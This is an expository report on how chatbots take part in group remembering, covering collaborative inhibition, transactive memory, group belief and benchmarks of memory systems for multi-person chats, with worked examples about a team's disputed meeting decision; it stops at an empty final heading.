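# Chatbots in group remembering and shared belief

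## How groups remember together, and the ways a chatbot joins in

In group remembering, several people piece together a past event by talking it over, asking whoever is likely to know, or checking shared records. A family might reconstruct a holiday this way, and a work team might reconstruct last quarter's decisions. The process produces both individual memories and a shared belief about what happened, which the group then acts on. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades, and philosophers disagree about what it means for a group to believe something. People now also ask chatbots (conversational systems built on language models) about the past, both alone and with others.

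In a hypothetical case, four colleagues disagree about what their team decided in March. Two remember moving a product launch to June. The third remembers only that they agreed to ask the client about June. The fourth came late to the meeting and remembers no decision. They argue in the team's message thread until one of them asks the chatbot their company has installed there what they decided. Within seconds it replies with two fluent sentences, which all four read.

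This can happen without any of the four lying or even being careless, because people rebuild an event from fragments each time they remember it. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the classic demonstration in 1932, which *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* summarizes. His participants recalled "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that was culturally unfamiliar to them. They changed the order of events, added causal links they felt were missing, and dropped what did not fit their schemas, or expectations of how stories usually go. Bartlett also saw these changes in chains of people, each retelling the previous person's version. Later researchers found the same kinds of changes when people retold a story repeatedly on their own and when they recalled it in pairs.

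According to *State-Dependent Memory*, people leave things out, elaborate and draw unnoticed inferences while they are taking an event in, and at recall they fill gaps in what they stored with general knowledge. So a colleague who expects meetings to end in decisions may have stored a firmer outcome than the March meeting produced, and may have made it firmer still since then. *Defending the narrative self* reports the argument of the psychologists Schacter and Addis that many such alterations are useful, because they interpret and update the past for present needs. For planning next month's work, an updated gist of the March meeting may well be more useful than a transcript. But it becomes a problem when four people each remember a different usable version and the group needs a single one.

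Some of those versions may contain false memories, which *Socially induced false memories in the absence of misinformation* defines as memories of events that did not happen. The term also covers false details of real events. A person with a false memory believes it and may remember it vividly. Someone who says "fine, June" just to end an argument, without believing it, does not have a false memory.

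### Three lines of research

In a transactive memory system, members of a group remember different things and know who remembers what. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) traces the idea to Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel, who in 1985 described a group-level memory system made up of the members' own memories and "the processes of communication that occur within the group". In a team of four, for example, only one person needs to remember a supplier's terms, provided that the others know whom to ask. A chatbot in the team's message thread gives them another place to ask. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) divides the memory that people keep outside their own heads into social memory, held by other people, and technological memory, held on paper or in computers. A chatbot is technological, but people question it in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague, and may assume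 that it knows the team as a colleague would.

Researchers of collaborative recall study whether people remember more when they remember together. The answer depends on the comparison. A group that talks usually recalls more than any one person does. A more demanding baseline is the nominal group, in which the same number of people recall alone and the experimenter pools their answers, removing duplicates. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits* gives an example in which two people learn seven items, A to G. One later recalls A, C and D, and the other recalls A, B, D and F, so their nominal score is five (A, B, C, D and F). If a pair working together recalled only four items, the difference would be an instance of collaborative inhibition, the shortfall of a talking group against a nominal group of the same size. Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative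 versus nominal groups*, reviews more than 25 years of work on this shortfall and reports a consensus that its causes are more cognitive than social, meaning that something about hearing others recall interferes with one's own recall.

If that result carries over from word lists to meetings, the four colleagues would have recovered more about March by each writing down what they remembered before anyone opened the thread. But their pooled notes would still have contradicted one another. To get a nominal score, the experimenter counts the correct items in the pool, which requires knowing which ones are correct, and the colleagues don't know that.

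The third line of research concerns social contagion of memory, in which a person later reports, as their own memory, something false that another speaker supplied. *Memory's Malleability* traces this work to Elizabeth Loftus's experiments, in which participants saw slides of a traffic accident, read a description that contradicted the slides in places, and then recalled what they had seen. In the later, conversational version, a volunteer and an actor posing as a second volunteer look at pictures of ordinary rooms and take turns recalling the objects. The actor includes a few that were never there, such as a toaster in the kitchen. Afterwards the volunteers list the objects alone, with nobody present to agree with, and they still include more of the false ones than people who heard no such suggestion.

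All three bodies of work developed from studies of people remembering with other people. Applying them to the thread with the chatbot is an inference, though a reasonable one in places. For instance, listeners accept a falsehood more readily when they trust its source, so whether the four colleagues accept the chatbot's errors should depend a good deal on how much they trust it.

### What the team believes

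Suppose the chatbot replies that the team moved the launch to June. Does the team now believe it?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a simple summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued against this view with a series of cases. In one, every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of how the others would react. Few people would say that the department holds this view. A defender of the account can add the condition that the members also know of one another's belief, but Gilbert has a case against that version too. A company sets up a dress code committee and a telephone committee, which happen to have the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office,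 and all of them know that they all think so. The dress code committee may well hold that view, but the telephone committee seems to have no view on the matter.

Those two cases suggest that members sharing a belief is not enough to make it the group's belief, and another suggests that it is not necessary either. When a group of politicians votes for a ban because their voters want it, even though none of them personally supports it, observers would ordinarily still attribute the position to the group.

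Gilbert's own proposal, the joint acceptance account, is roughly that a group believes something when its members have openly shown one another that they are ready to accept it together as the group's view, and all of them know this. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a discussion of Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, describes it as an account on which groups have "a mind of their own". Some critics reply that this is acceptance rather than belief, since a group can adopt a position because it suits the group's goals, whatever the evidence. Shokri, in an article forthcoming in the journal *Dialogue*, again explains group belief through the beliefs of individual members, but in a different way. Enough of them must believe the claim in light of considerations that belong to the group, and must also believe that the majority does the same.

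The critics have a point about the word, but this report uses "group belief" to mean what members jointly accept as the group's view, because researchers can observe joint acceptance and it has consequences. This differs from what any one member privately believes and from what all members privately believe.

The thread shows how easily these diverge. The two colleagues who remembered June feel confirmed. The latecomer, who has no memory to check the reply against, believes it. The third colleague still remembers only a plan to ask the client, but lets the matter drop, and someone enters June in the project plan. The team has now accepted June, but only three of its four members believe it, so the belief is not shared by all. If the team had in fact chosen nothing, and in May the third colleague sincerely recalls that it chose June, that is social contagion, occurring some time after the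 group belief was settled.

To follow all this, a researcher would have to question the members separately, before and after the chatbot's reply, and also look at the plan. An experiment with one person and one chatbot can measure how a member's belief changes, but not what a group would later accept.

Orianne and Eustache (2023), in *Collective memory*, hold that only individuals remember, though never entirely alone. They reserve the term "social memory" for what a society passes on through communication, especially writing, printing and newer media. In their terms, the entry in the plan is social memory, and it will still read "June" whatever the four colleagues come to remember.

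### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot has not witnessed the events that a group remembers. It runs on a language model, a program that developers first train on a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words, and then train further to give useful replies. When someone asks a question, the surrounding software gives the model the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, and sometimes also notes stored from earlier conversations, search results, or a document from a connected tool. The model then produces its reply piece by piece.

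How useful a reply about the March meeting is depends on whether the chatbot drew on its training, the thread or the minutes. The training text almost certainly held nothing about this team, so a reply based only on training is a guess from how such meetings usually end. (Bartlett's participants also filled gaps with what was usual, but they had read the story.) A reply based on the thread can only rearrange what the colleagues have just written. It may repeat the majority's version in different words, and the colleagues may then count it as a third witness for June. If the software finds the minutes, the reply may be better than anything the four could recall together. The wording may not reveal which source the chatbot used.

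Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and found that assistants often still handle context, identity and authority around one user, even when more people take part. The standard input format usually has a single "user" role for everything that humans write, and an assistant can treat one person's words as another's, which is a problem when a group is disputing who agreed to what.

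### Four ways of joining

The colleagues asked their question in a shared thread. People also bring chatbots into public threads online, consult the same model separately in private, and have a chatbot take notes.

OpenAI built the simplest version of the shared thread, a group chat that includes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025. From 20 November, the company extended it worldwide to logged-in users of its free and individual paid plans. Up to twenty people could join through a link. ChatGPT replied when someone mentioned it, and sometimes unprompted, depending on the conversation. It could search the web, but it did not use its saved notes about individual users or make new ones from the group's messages.

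OpenAI's suggested uses included "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee", which is more or less what the four colleagues want. For a question about March, the chatbot would have had little to go on beyond the thread, any files the members uploaded, and the public web. Its impartiality was also open to doubt, because a user who added people to an existing private chat brought a copy of that chat into the group, so the model could already have one member's account when the discussion began.

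According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, but members elsewhere can keep writing in them for as long as messaging stays enabled.

The closest current example is in workplace messaging software. Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, reported on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. Someone in a thread types @ChatGPT followed by a request, and everyone in the thread can see the reply. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that the assistant draws on the conversation available to it and on tools the organization has connected, and that at launch it does not save or use memories. The connected account's permissions determine what it can read in those tools. A colleague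 may be able to open the March minutes when the assistant cannot, and a reply written without the minutes may look the same as one written with them.

Slack's *ChatGPT* listing, which limits the app to business and enterprise subscribers, suggests that teams use it to summarize a discussion into "decisions, owners, and next steps". Such summaries are appealing, but a format with a place for decisions might lead the chatbot to record an open question as a decision, turning "ask the client about June" into "June". This risk is inferred from the format, not measured.

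Other current products give the group a shared store of chats, files or documents. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes shared projects, also available on free plans, in which ChatGPT can draw on the chats and files that members have added. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in the Pages feature of ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace, several people edit one document while each separately consults their own ChatGPT.

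Summoning a chatbot in public works much like mentioning one in Slack, except that the readers are mostly strangers. Users of X, for example, tag Grok under a post, and anyone who opens the thread can see the answer. These readers seldom have a joint position to accept, so the answer mainly affects what each of them believes.

Private consultation is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the group's conversation. Each of the four colleagues could have asked a chatbot alone and come back with the result. In Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, David Petrou, the founder of Continua, which adds a chatbot to existing group chats, described friends making plans this way: "It's almost like dueling ChatGPT responses for us." Petrou has a product to sell, but the same article reported that most users so far preferred to deal with AI one on one. The colleagues' answers might agree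 because they all came from one model, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. They might also differ for reasons unrelated to March. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes a connection that lets a person's own ChatGPT search and summarize the Slack channels that person can open. Two colleagues with access to different channels would be asking about different records.

A chatbot that takes notes joins in before any disagreement, because it writes the account that people will later consult. *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* (杨, 2026) describes a ChatGPT meeting plugin that records the audio, stores the minutes, and summarizes the points, decisions and next steps most relevant to the user. The user can share the minutes with the team or keep them private. If one of the colleagues had run it in March and kept the minutes private, the other three would still be arguing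 from memory.

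## Knowing who knows what when one member is a chatbot

If one of the four colleagues had kept private minutes of the March meeting, the other three would not have known to ask for them. The theory of transactive memory is largely about what group members know about each other's knowledge, such as who has minutes of a meeting.

### The directory

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) explains that the psychologist Daniel Wegner built the theory up from the individual. People take in information, store it and later retrieve it. They also have metamemory, a sense of what they do and don't know, which extends to information stored elsewhere. Someone who keeps a soup recipe in a notebook only has to remember that it is there. Another person can store information for them in the same way. When the members of a group keep track of what the others know, they have what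 Wegner called a directory of "who knows what". Each member keeps a version of it in their head, and the versions can disagree.

When new information arrives, members use the directory to pass it to whoever usually handles that subject. That person stores the details, while the others remember only whom to ask. When someone needs the details, they use the directory to find that person.

Group members build their directory of who knows what mostly by talking. Yan and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of transactive memory systems in 2021. Their abstract, reproduced in *Transactive Memory Systems*, reports that these systems form when people communicate about expertise and that groups update them by communicating further. But the review also reports that a system can develop without direct conversation between members, and that a well-developed one does not guarantee that members share information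 well, a problem that psychologists study with hidden-profile tasks.

A good directory seems to matter most when circumstances change. Argote and Ren (2012) describe a simulation by Ren and colleagues in which transactive memory was more valuable when problems changed and knowledge went out of date than when problems stayed the same. That makes sense, since a team facing a new problem has no routine to follow and has to find the right person quickly.

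Researchers rarely observe a directory directly and usually measure three signs of one instead. Specialization is the extent to which members hold different knowledge and recognize one another's expertise. Credibility is how much they trust that expertise, and coordination is how smoothly they divide the work. A team can show all three signs and still have an inaccurate directory, for instance if everyone confidently takes legal questions to a colleague who is wrong about the law. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, also object that researchers tend to measure transactive memory at one moment although it develops over time. Both weaknesses affect the evidence on chatbots.

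### One question, two routes

Suppose the launch does move, and a team member named Amal needs to know whether it is too late to cancel an order of boxes due in three weeks. Amal remembers that Bea deals with the supplier, because Bea negotiated the contract in January. The person who answered the phone in April remembered this too, and passed the call to Bea when the supplier rang to offer easier terms. Amal asks Bea, who replies that the contract requires thirty days' notice but the supplier agreed by phone to accept fourteen. She adds that Carl in the warehouse would know whether the boxes have already shipped.

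Amal now has an answer, a warning that part of it is based on a phone call, and a new entry for Carl in the directory. Bea now knows that somebody is thinking of cancelling, and she can speak up if the terms change again.

Now suppose Amal asks the chatbot. It searches the files it can open, finds the contract, and replies that cancellation requires thirty days' notice. This describes the contract correctly. Delivery is twenty-one days away, so Amal concludes that it is too late to cancel, and the company pays for boxes it doesn't want.

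The trouble began with Amal's entry for the chatbot, which was something like "knows our contracts". A better entry would have been "can find the written contracts that my account can open". People can guess fairly well what a colleague knows from the colleague's job and history. To guess what a workplace chatbot can find, they would have to know its connections and permissions. Two members may need different entries for the same chatbot because their accounts may open different contracts.

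The new information also failed to reach Amal in April. A person who takes a call about boxes would think to tell Bea, but hardly anyone would think to tell the chatbot. Unless Bea wrote the fourteen days down in a file it could search, the chatbot had no way to retrieve them. A stored note that Bea handles the supplier might have led it to add "check with Bea", but without one it gave an answer that looked complete, and Amal asked no one else. Bea never heard the question, so she could not correct the reply.

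Asking Bea can fail too. She might be on leave, misremember the call, or have left the company, in which case everyone's directory still lists someone who is gone. A chatbot with the contract would then be much better than nothing. The chatbot would be more useful still if Bea had recorded the call, which she has more reason to do once her colleagues start asking a chatbot instead of her.

### What people learn about a chatbot, and what it stores about them

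Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers about collaborating with generative AI. They chose people who used it regularly, and 11 of the 14 used it daily or almost daily. The interviews averaged 29 minutes and covered expertise, trust and the division of work. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

These people had learned to trust the systems mostly for improving the wording of a text whose content they had already checked, and to distrust facts that the systems supplied. One participant called AI "very reliable at spreading fake news". Yet the participants kept using AI and checked what it gave them. Meske and colleagues take this as a departure from transactive memory theory, which in their reading predicts that people will drop an unreliable source. They propose adding "trust markers" to the directory to prompt people to check. It may be less of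 a departure than they suggest, since people also keep consulting colleagues who are often wrong and double-check what those colleagues tell them.

The interviews do not show how well people check a chatbot's answers. To catch the error about the boxes, Amal would have had to know about the phone call or think of asking Bea. Someone checking a chatbot's answer about the team often needs to know which teammate knows what. The participants did not apply the same care to what people told them. One said of a supervisor that "if he says it like that, then it must be that way". In the theory's terms, the supervisor has high credibility, but trusting him this way is not obviously a better way to find out the truth.

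The AI's recognition of what participants knew was much weaker. Participants said the system picked up something of their background during a conversation but didn't retain it. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one said. Colleagues, by contrast, remembered what a person worked on and sometimes came to them with a question or an idea, while the AI responded only when asked. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no persistent metamemory, only a temporary version confined to the conversation.

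That conclusion is too general for the evidence. The article does not date the interviews, and some chatbots now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, depending on the product and its settings. A chatbot with such notes could in principle retain the fact that Bea handles the supplier, as a colleague would. The interviews do show that these 14 people noticed an asymmetry in the systems they used. But they are one side's reports, from enthusiastic users, and the researchers did not study anyone's team.

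An experiment can test whether a person's idea of what a system can do is accurate, which interviews cannot. In a study by Marjieh and colleagues (2024), also summarized in *Transactive Memory Systems*, each participant repeatedly divided three kinds of task between themselves and two bots: identifying a blurry image, making out a noisy voice command and solving an anagram. To do well, participants had to try the bots out and remember which was good at what. In some cases they allocated the tasks about as well as the best-known mathematical strategies for this sort of problem. So people can learn accurately what machines are good at, at least when the tasks fall into a few clear types and they get many attempts. But a workplace chatbot gets questions of every type, and someone in Amal's position may never learn that an answer was wrong.

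Whether a machine that cannot keep track of its colleagues counts as a member of the system depends partly on how membership is defined. Konstantin Hopf and colleagues (2024) studied teams of humans and intelligent agents in knowledge work. Meske and colleagues report that the study found AI systems do enough to qualify as members, and that people are more likely to see an AI system as a team member when it performs well. The finding about performance seems more useful, because a team will route questions to anything that answers them well, whether or not theorists call it a member.

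A study by Bienefeld and colleagues (2023), whose abstract appears in *Transactive Memory Systems*, comes closest to evidence from real teams at work. In it, 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses worked in teams to treat simulated patients with an AI agent available. In the higher-performing teams, the more members drew information from the agent, the more they proposed new hypotheses and spoke up. The other teams showed no such link. In both groups of teams, the more members drew information from human colleagues, the less they proposed new hypotheses and spoke up.

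The researchers observed whom the teams chose to consult and did not assign anyone to a source, so the result does not establish that teams should ask the AI agent. Teams that are already thinking well may have time to query it, while struggling teams may have to keep asking their own members for basic facts. Meske and colleagues cite the study as finding that access to AI knowledge "leads to" more sharing within the team. That claim is stronger than an observational design supports, and it omits the restriction to higher-performing teams.

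### Who said what

To keep a directory of who knows what on a team, a chatbot must first tell the team's members apart. Several research groups published tests of this ability in 2026. Most of the tests evaluate memory systems, software that extracts facts from past conversations, stores them, and gives the language model the ones that seem relevant to a new question. The alternative is to give the model the whole conversation every time, which becomes expensive as the history grows.

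*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests memory systems on chats from 43 invented social groups of four to thirty members, including families, friends and hobby clubs. A language model generated the chats, and a person reviewed each of the 1,031 questions. Some questions are about who expressed a view, who dissented from a decision, or what one member knows about another. Four open-source memory systems (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Cognee), all using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model to write the answers, scored between 0.12 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model scored 0.346 when the software stored every message whole and fetched the ten closest matches, and 0.370 when it received the full conversation.

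So most of the loss happened when these systems condensed the conversation. Owolabi traces part of it to how they store facts. They were built for one user, and when one member says something about another, they tend to store it under the speaker. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants a directory of what each member knows. People learn who knows what from remarks like "Ask Bea, she sorted out the boxes," but a system with this defect would store that remark under the speaker rather than Bea. The systems also let a group's consensus overwrite individual dissent. In the March dispute, the record would omit the colleague who remembered only a plan to ask the client.

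Both defects look fixable. Owolabi built an experimental system that files each fact under the person it concerns, and scores on questions about who said what rose to 0.78, from a range of 0.25–0.46. Another system, designed to keep dissent, scored 0.70 on questions about group decisions. Three other kinds of failure remained.

Owolabi deliberately chose GPT-4o-mini, a model without extended reasoning, because a strong model can guess answers when the memory system leaves out information. The memory systems still trailed the two methods that keep the conversation intact when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, so the use of a weak, dated model doesn't explain that gap. It does affect the score of 0.370, however. While building the test, Owolabi had a language model answer every question from the plain text, and it averaged 0.95. Owolabi used that check to screen the material, so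 the figure overstates what the model can do, but it suggests that a capable model reading the entire chat can answer far more than GPT-4o-mini did. Newer models can still fail when the relevant facts are scattered through a long conversation. Owolabi cites EverMemBench, a separate test built on workplace conversations, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered 26.5% of the questions that required combining several facts when it had the full conversation, and 88.4% when the testers gave it the relevant passages.

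Invented chats may also be tidier or stranger than real ones. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that already had an assistant in them. It tests recalling a fact separately from using it. In one chat, nine people plan a trip for May 1 and later move it to April 30. A recall question is about something the group settled. For a use question, the assistant is told to post a reminder about booking tickets, with no mention of the date change, and it loses points if it mentions May 1.

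Hu and colleagues tested 14 set-ups, with models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The best memory system scored slightly higher on recall than the same model reading the full chat, but far lower on using remembered facts. The full-chat method did worse when plans changed. It scored 0.505 on requests that depended on a single remembered fact and 0.303 on those where an older statement conflicted with a newer one.

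| Test | What the model worked from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Owolabi, all questions | Four memory systems | 0.12–0.18 |
| | Whole messages, ten closest matches | 0.346 |
| | Full conversation | 0.370 |
| Hu and colleagues, recall | Best memory system | 0.621 |
| | Full conversation | 0.570 |
| Hu and colleagues, use | Best memory system | 0.247 |
| | Full conversation | 0.431 |

The scores from the two papers are not comparable because the questions, models and grading all differ. Hu and colleagues also describe a third test, GroupMemBench, which has 715 questions about synthetic conversations and covers what each speaker believes. From it and similar work they conclude, as Owolabi does, that systems designed for one user tend to confuse speakers or overwrite what people said earlier.

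None of this quite measures a directory of expertise. Knowing that Bea mentioned the supplier differs from knowing that she is the person to ask about it, though people infer the second from the first almost without noticing. A memory system that has attributed Bea's remark to Carl cannot make that inference.

### Whether people stay specialized

A group's directory of who knows what is useful only if its members know different things. A general-purpose chatbot can give each member passable answers on the others' subjects, and members may come to rely on it for their own subjects.

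Worries of this sort are older than chatbots. According to Meske and colleagues' summary, a 2011 paper by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that people treat search engines as a partner in transactive memory and remember where to find information rather than the information itself. This became known as the "Google effect". In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from this paper, which did not replicate. That experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people remember where to look, so the failure casts doubt on the better-known claim but does not refute it. The participants were also individuals with a computer, so the study provides little evidence about how colleagues divide up knowledge.

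*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a large field experiment at Procter & Gamble that comes closer. Between May and July 2024, 826 employees took part in one-day online workshops, and the analysis covers 791 of these employees. They worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers assigned them to work either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. In half of the set-ups, participants also had a chatbot built on GPT-4, now an old model, and received an hour of training beforehand. Expert evaluators then rated each proposal for quality and for how technical it was, without knowing which set-up had produced it.

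Compared with individuals without the chatbot, pairs without it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on quality, individuals with it 0.37 higher, and pairs with it 0.39 higher. On average, a second person added almost nothing when the first had a chatbot. Pairs with the chatbot may still have been more likely to produce the very best proposals. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, against roughly 6% for individuals without it, and individuals with the chatbot did not clearly improve on that 6%.

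The result on specialization was starker. Without the chatbot, people in R&D tended to propose technical solutions and commercial people tended to propose commercial ones, but with it this difference disappeared. Similarly, proposals from pairs without the chatbot clustered at the technical or the commercial end, perhaps because one partner dominated, while proposals from pairs with it were spread more evenly between the two. The more balanced proposals were no lower in quality.

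This is good evidence that a chatbot can blur specialization in what people produce, but weaker evidence that it does so in what they know. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences were the chatbot's, nearly word for word. If the chatbot tends to write balanced proposals whoever is asking, the two departments' proposals would converge even if nobody in either department had learned anything about the other's work. The paper rightly points out that people can keep a chatbot's wording after a lot of careful prompting and checking, but doing this on one day does not give a marketer a chemist's expertise. The researchers also did not test, weeks later, whether participants had become more or less likely to take a question to the other department.

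Colleagues may still have contributed something the chatbot did not. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without the chatbot chose their best idea about half the time, while chatbot users, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. The paper suggests that a chatbot tends to agree where a colleague would object. The chatbot users still ended up with better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

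A lasting effect on a team would take longer than a day to appear, and the main source on such effects is a simulation that Figge, Anderson and Lewis published in *Strategic Organization* in 2026. According to the McCombs School of Business' *AI*, an account from Anderson's own university, the model builds on earlier work with software engineering teams and follows three kinds of knowledge over five years: what individuals know, what the team knows collectively, and what the AI contributes. Individual and collective learning reinforce each other, so when one slows, the other eventually does too.

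A team's shared knowledge grows only if the team learns faster than it forgets. In the simulation, AI at first raised both individual and collective learning, and productivity climbed to 12.5 times its starting level. But AI also helped people specialize more deeply in their own jobs, and the model assumes that deep specialists find it harder to talk to one another about the joint task. Collective forgetting overtook collective learning after only five weeks. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was about three times its starting level, roughly 75% below the peak.

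If the model is right, a manager watching output would have seen only improvement for several months after the team's shared knowledge began to decline. Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, names two mechanisms for this decline. People specialize so quickly that they lose track of one another's work, and even of "who knows what", and AI takes over some of the tasks through which the team used to build shared knowledge.

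The numbers deserve little weight because they come from what the university calls a typical set of parameters, not from a real team. A fall of three quarters from the peak also does not mean that the team would have been better off without AI, since productivity was still three times what it had been, and a team without AI would also have changed in three years. The central mechanism does not depend on AI either. In *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, Anderson and Lewis (2005) had already found in simulation that a transactive memory system can produce so much specialization that later productivity suffers. *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption* then simulated shocks such as staff turnover, reorganization and new technology. The 2026 paper adds a technology that speeds up specialization. The model assumes that chatbots do this, so its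 output cannot be evidence that they do.

The Procter & Gamble results seem to contradict that assumption, because there the chatbot made specialists' work more alike, while in the simulation AI drives specialists apart. Both could be true, since the employees spent a day on a task that spans two departments, and the simulated engineers spend years on their own parts of a project. Both effects may also lead colleagues to call each other less. A commercial employee who can get a decent technical paragraph from a chatbot has less reason to call someone in R&D, and an engineer too absorbed in one module to follow anyone else's has less reason to call the people working on the others. Such calls are how people keep their directories of who knows what current. This is an inference from two very different studies, neither of which counted calls.

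Meske and colleagues cite some evidence from Fügener and colleagues (2021) that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person. Small groups still benefited overall, but larger groups could do worse because they depend more on their members knowing different things and lose more when members' errors become correlated.

The harm may appear only when the machine's information goes out of date. The University of Passau's *study on knowledge loss due to ai* describes this pattern in research by Jin Gerlach and Don Lange on machine learning systems that take over expert tasks, such as quality control in a factory. Employees use their expertise less, then forget it or leave, and new hires acquire less of it. As the world changes, the system needs updating, which takes the expertise the company has been losing. Although the research is not about chatbots, Amal's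 team could end up in much the same position. If everyone asks the chatbot about the boxes and Bea takes another job, the contract will still specify thirty days, and nobody will remember that the supplier agreed to fourteen.

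## How one speaker's recall changes what the others retrieve

A group can also fail to recall something even when the members who know it are present and talking. Suppose three people study the same thirty words, then recall them alone, writing down nine, eight and seven. Of those 24 words, eight are duplicates, so their combined score, called the nominal group score, is 16. Three other people study the list, recall it together and produce 13. The difference, here three words, is called collaborative inhibition. Since 13 is still more than any of the first three recalled alone, the people who recalled together would have no reason to think they had lost anything.

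Weldon and Bellinger named the effect in 1997. According to Guynn, they started from the known result that people brainstorming together usually produce fewer new ideas than the same number working alone, and wondered whether the same was true of remembering. They found that groups also recalled less than the same number of people working alone, both for word lists and for "War of the Ghosts", the story Bartlett had used.

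### Why listening gets in the way

The shortfall doesn't seem to occur just because people make less effort in a group. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, cite two studies in which it remained even when experimenters raised people's motivation.

In Guynn's review, the best-supported explanation is retrieval strategy disruption. People organize what they learn in their own way and recall it best in that order. One of the four colleagues might recall the March meeting by following the agenda, and another by picturing who sat where. While the first goes through the agenda aloud, the second loses track of which seat she had reached, and may never recall a remark from someone at the far end of the table.

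If collaborative inhibition happens because other speakers disrupt the order in which a person recalls things, people whose recall is less organized should lose less. Guynn describes an experiment in which people studied the material with their attention divided, which left their recall less organized, and collaborative inhibition disappeared. There are rival explanations, and several may be true at once. Some researchers think that hearing one item suppresses others in the listener's memory, in which case the loss could outlast the conversation, whereas a loss caused by disruption alone should end when the conversation does.

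Angne, Cornell and Zhang (2024), in *A context-based model of collaborative inhibition during memory search*, built a computer simulation of how such disruption could work. In it, a person's context is a running blend of what they have recently had in mind, and a word comes back more easily when the current context resembles the one in which they stored it. Each word a person recalls shifts the blend:

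new context = ρ × old context + β × context of the recalled word

Here β sets how far the word shifts the context, and ρ shrinks the old context so that the total stays the same size. Someone who has just recalled "apple" therefore becomes more likely to recall "pear". In a group, a listener who hears another person's word makes the same shift with probability *p*, and otherwise ignores the word. *Why Two Heads Together are Worse Than Apart* (Angne, Cornell and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a person who recalls "apple" from a shopping list, hears another person say "stapler", and recalls "paper" next. Over time, the members' contexts grow more alike, so they search the same parts of memory and leave other parts unsearched.

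The researchers tested the simulation on data from Gates and colleagues, whose 1,076 online participants studied sixty words and then recalled them, either alone or taking turns in a chat room. They set nearly everything to match the people who worked alone and adjusted only *p* to match the groups. The best fit was 0.2, meaning that listeners took up about one in five of the words they heard. But the simulated groups recalled fewer words than the nominal ones at every value of *p* above zero, so shared cues are enough to produce collaborative inhibition even if no one slacks off and no memories are suppressed. It is less certain that this is what happens in people's heads, because an older model with different assumptions predicted a similar shortfall, as Angne and colleagues acknowledge.

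### How much groups lose

Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, combined 64 studies and found that talking groups scored, on average, 0.56 standard deviations below nominal groups. Luo and colleagues later pooled 185 effects from studies with 19,492 participants and found a similar gap of 0.54. Their estimate fell to 0.40 when they corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished. The gap has also been shrinking over the years.

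The effect of group size is less clear. In the chat-room data, there was a significant shortfall in groups of three and four, but not in groups of two, eight or sixteen. Pairs might lose little because each person listens to only one other. The result for large groups is more surprising, because more voices should cause more disruption. Angne and colleagues suggest that it comes from the length of the list. Sixteen people working alone will between them recall nearly all of sixty words, so the nominal group's score can't rise much further. When the researchers made their simulated people give up sooner, so that no nominal group came close to the full list, the shortfall kept growing with group size. The experiment also had only twelve groups of eight and twelve of sixteen in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the list-length explanation is right, this limit would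 not apply to a large team in a real meeting, which contains far more than sixty details.

The shortfall may depend on how well the members know one another, but the evidence is mixed. Luo and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.75 among strangers and 0.45 among acquaintances, and no statistically significant shortfall among friends or couples. They credit transactive memory, which friends and couples may already have built up. If they are right, established teams may also lose less. However, Guynn cites studies that compared friends with strangers directly and found the same shortfall in both, and others that found it in married couples.

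A longer wait before recalling together probably helps more. In most of these experiments, people recall the material within minutes of studying it, when their own way of organizing it is still fresh. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists* (Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which a longer wait reduced the shortfall. In one, a week's wait removed it. Four colleagues who talk in May about a meeting in March may therefore disrupt one another less than the averages suggest, although they will also have forgotten more.

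### What people gain from recalling together

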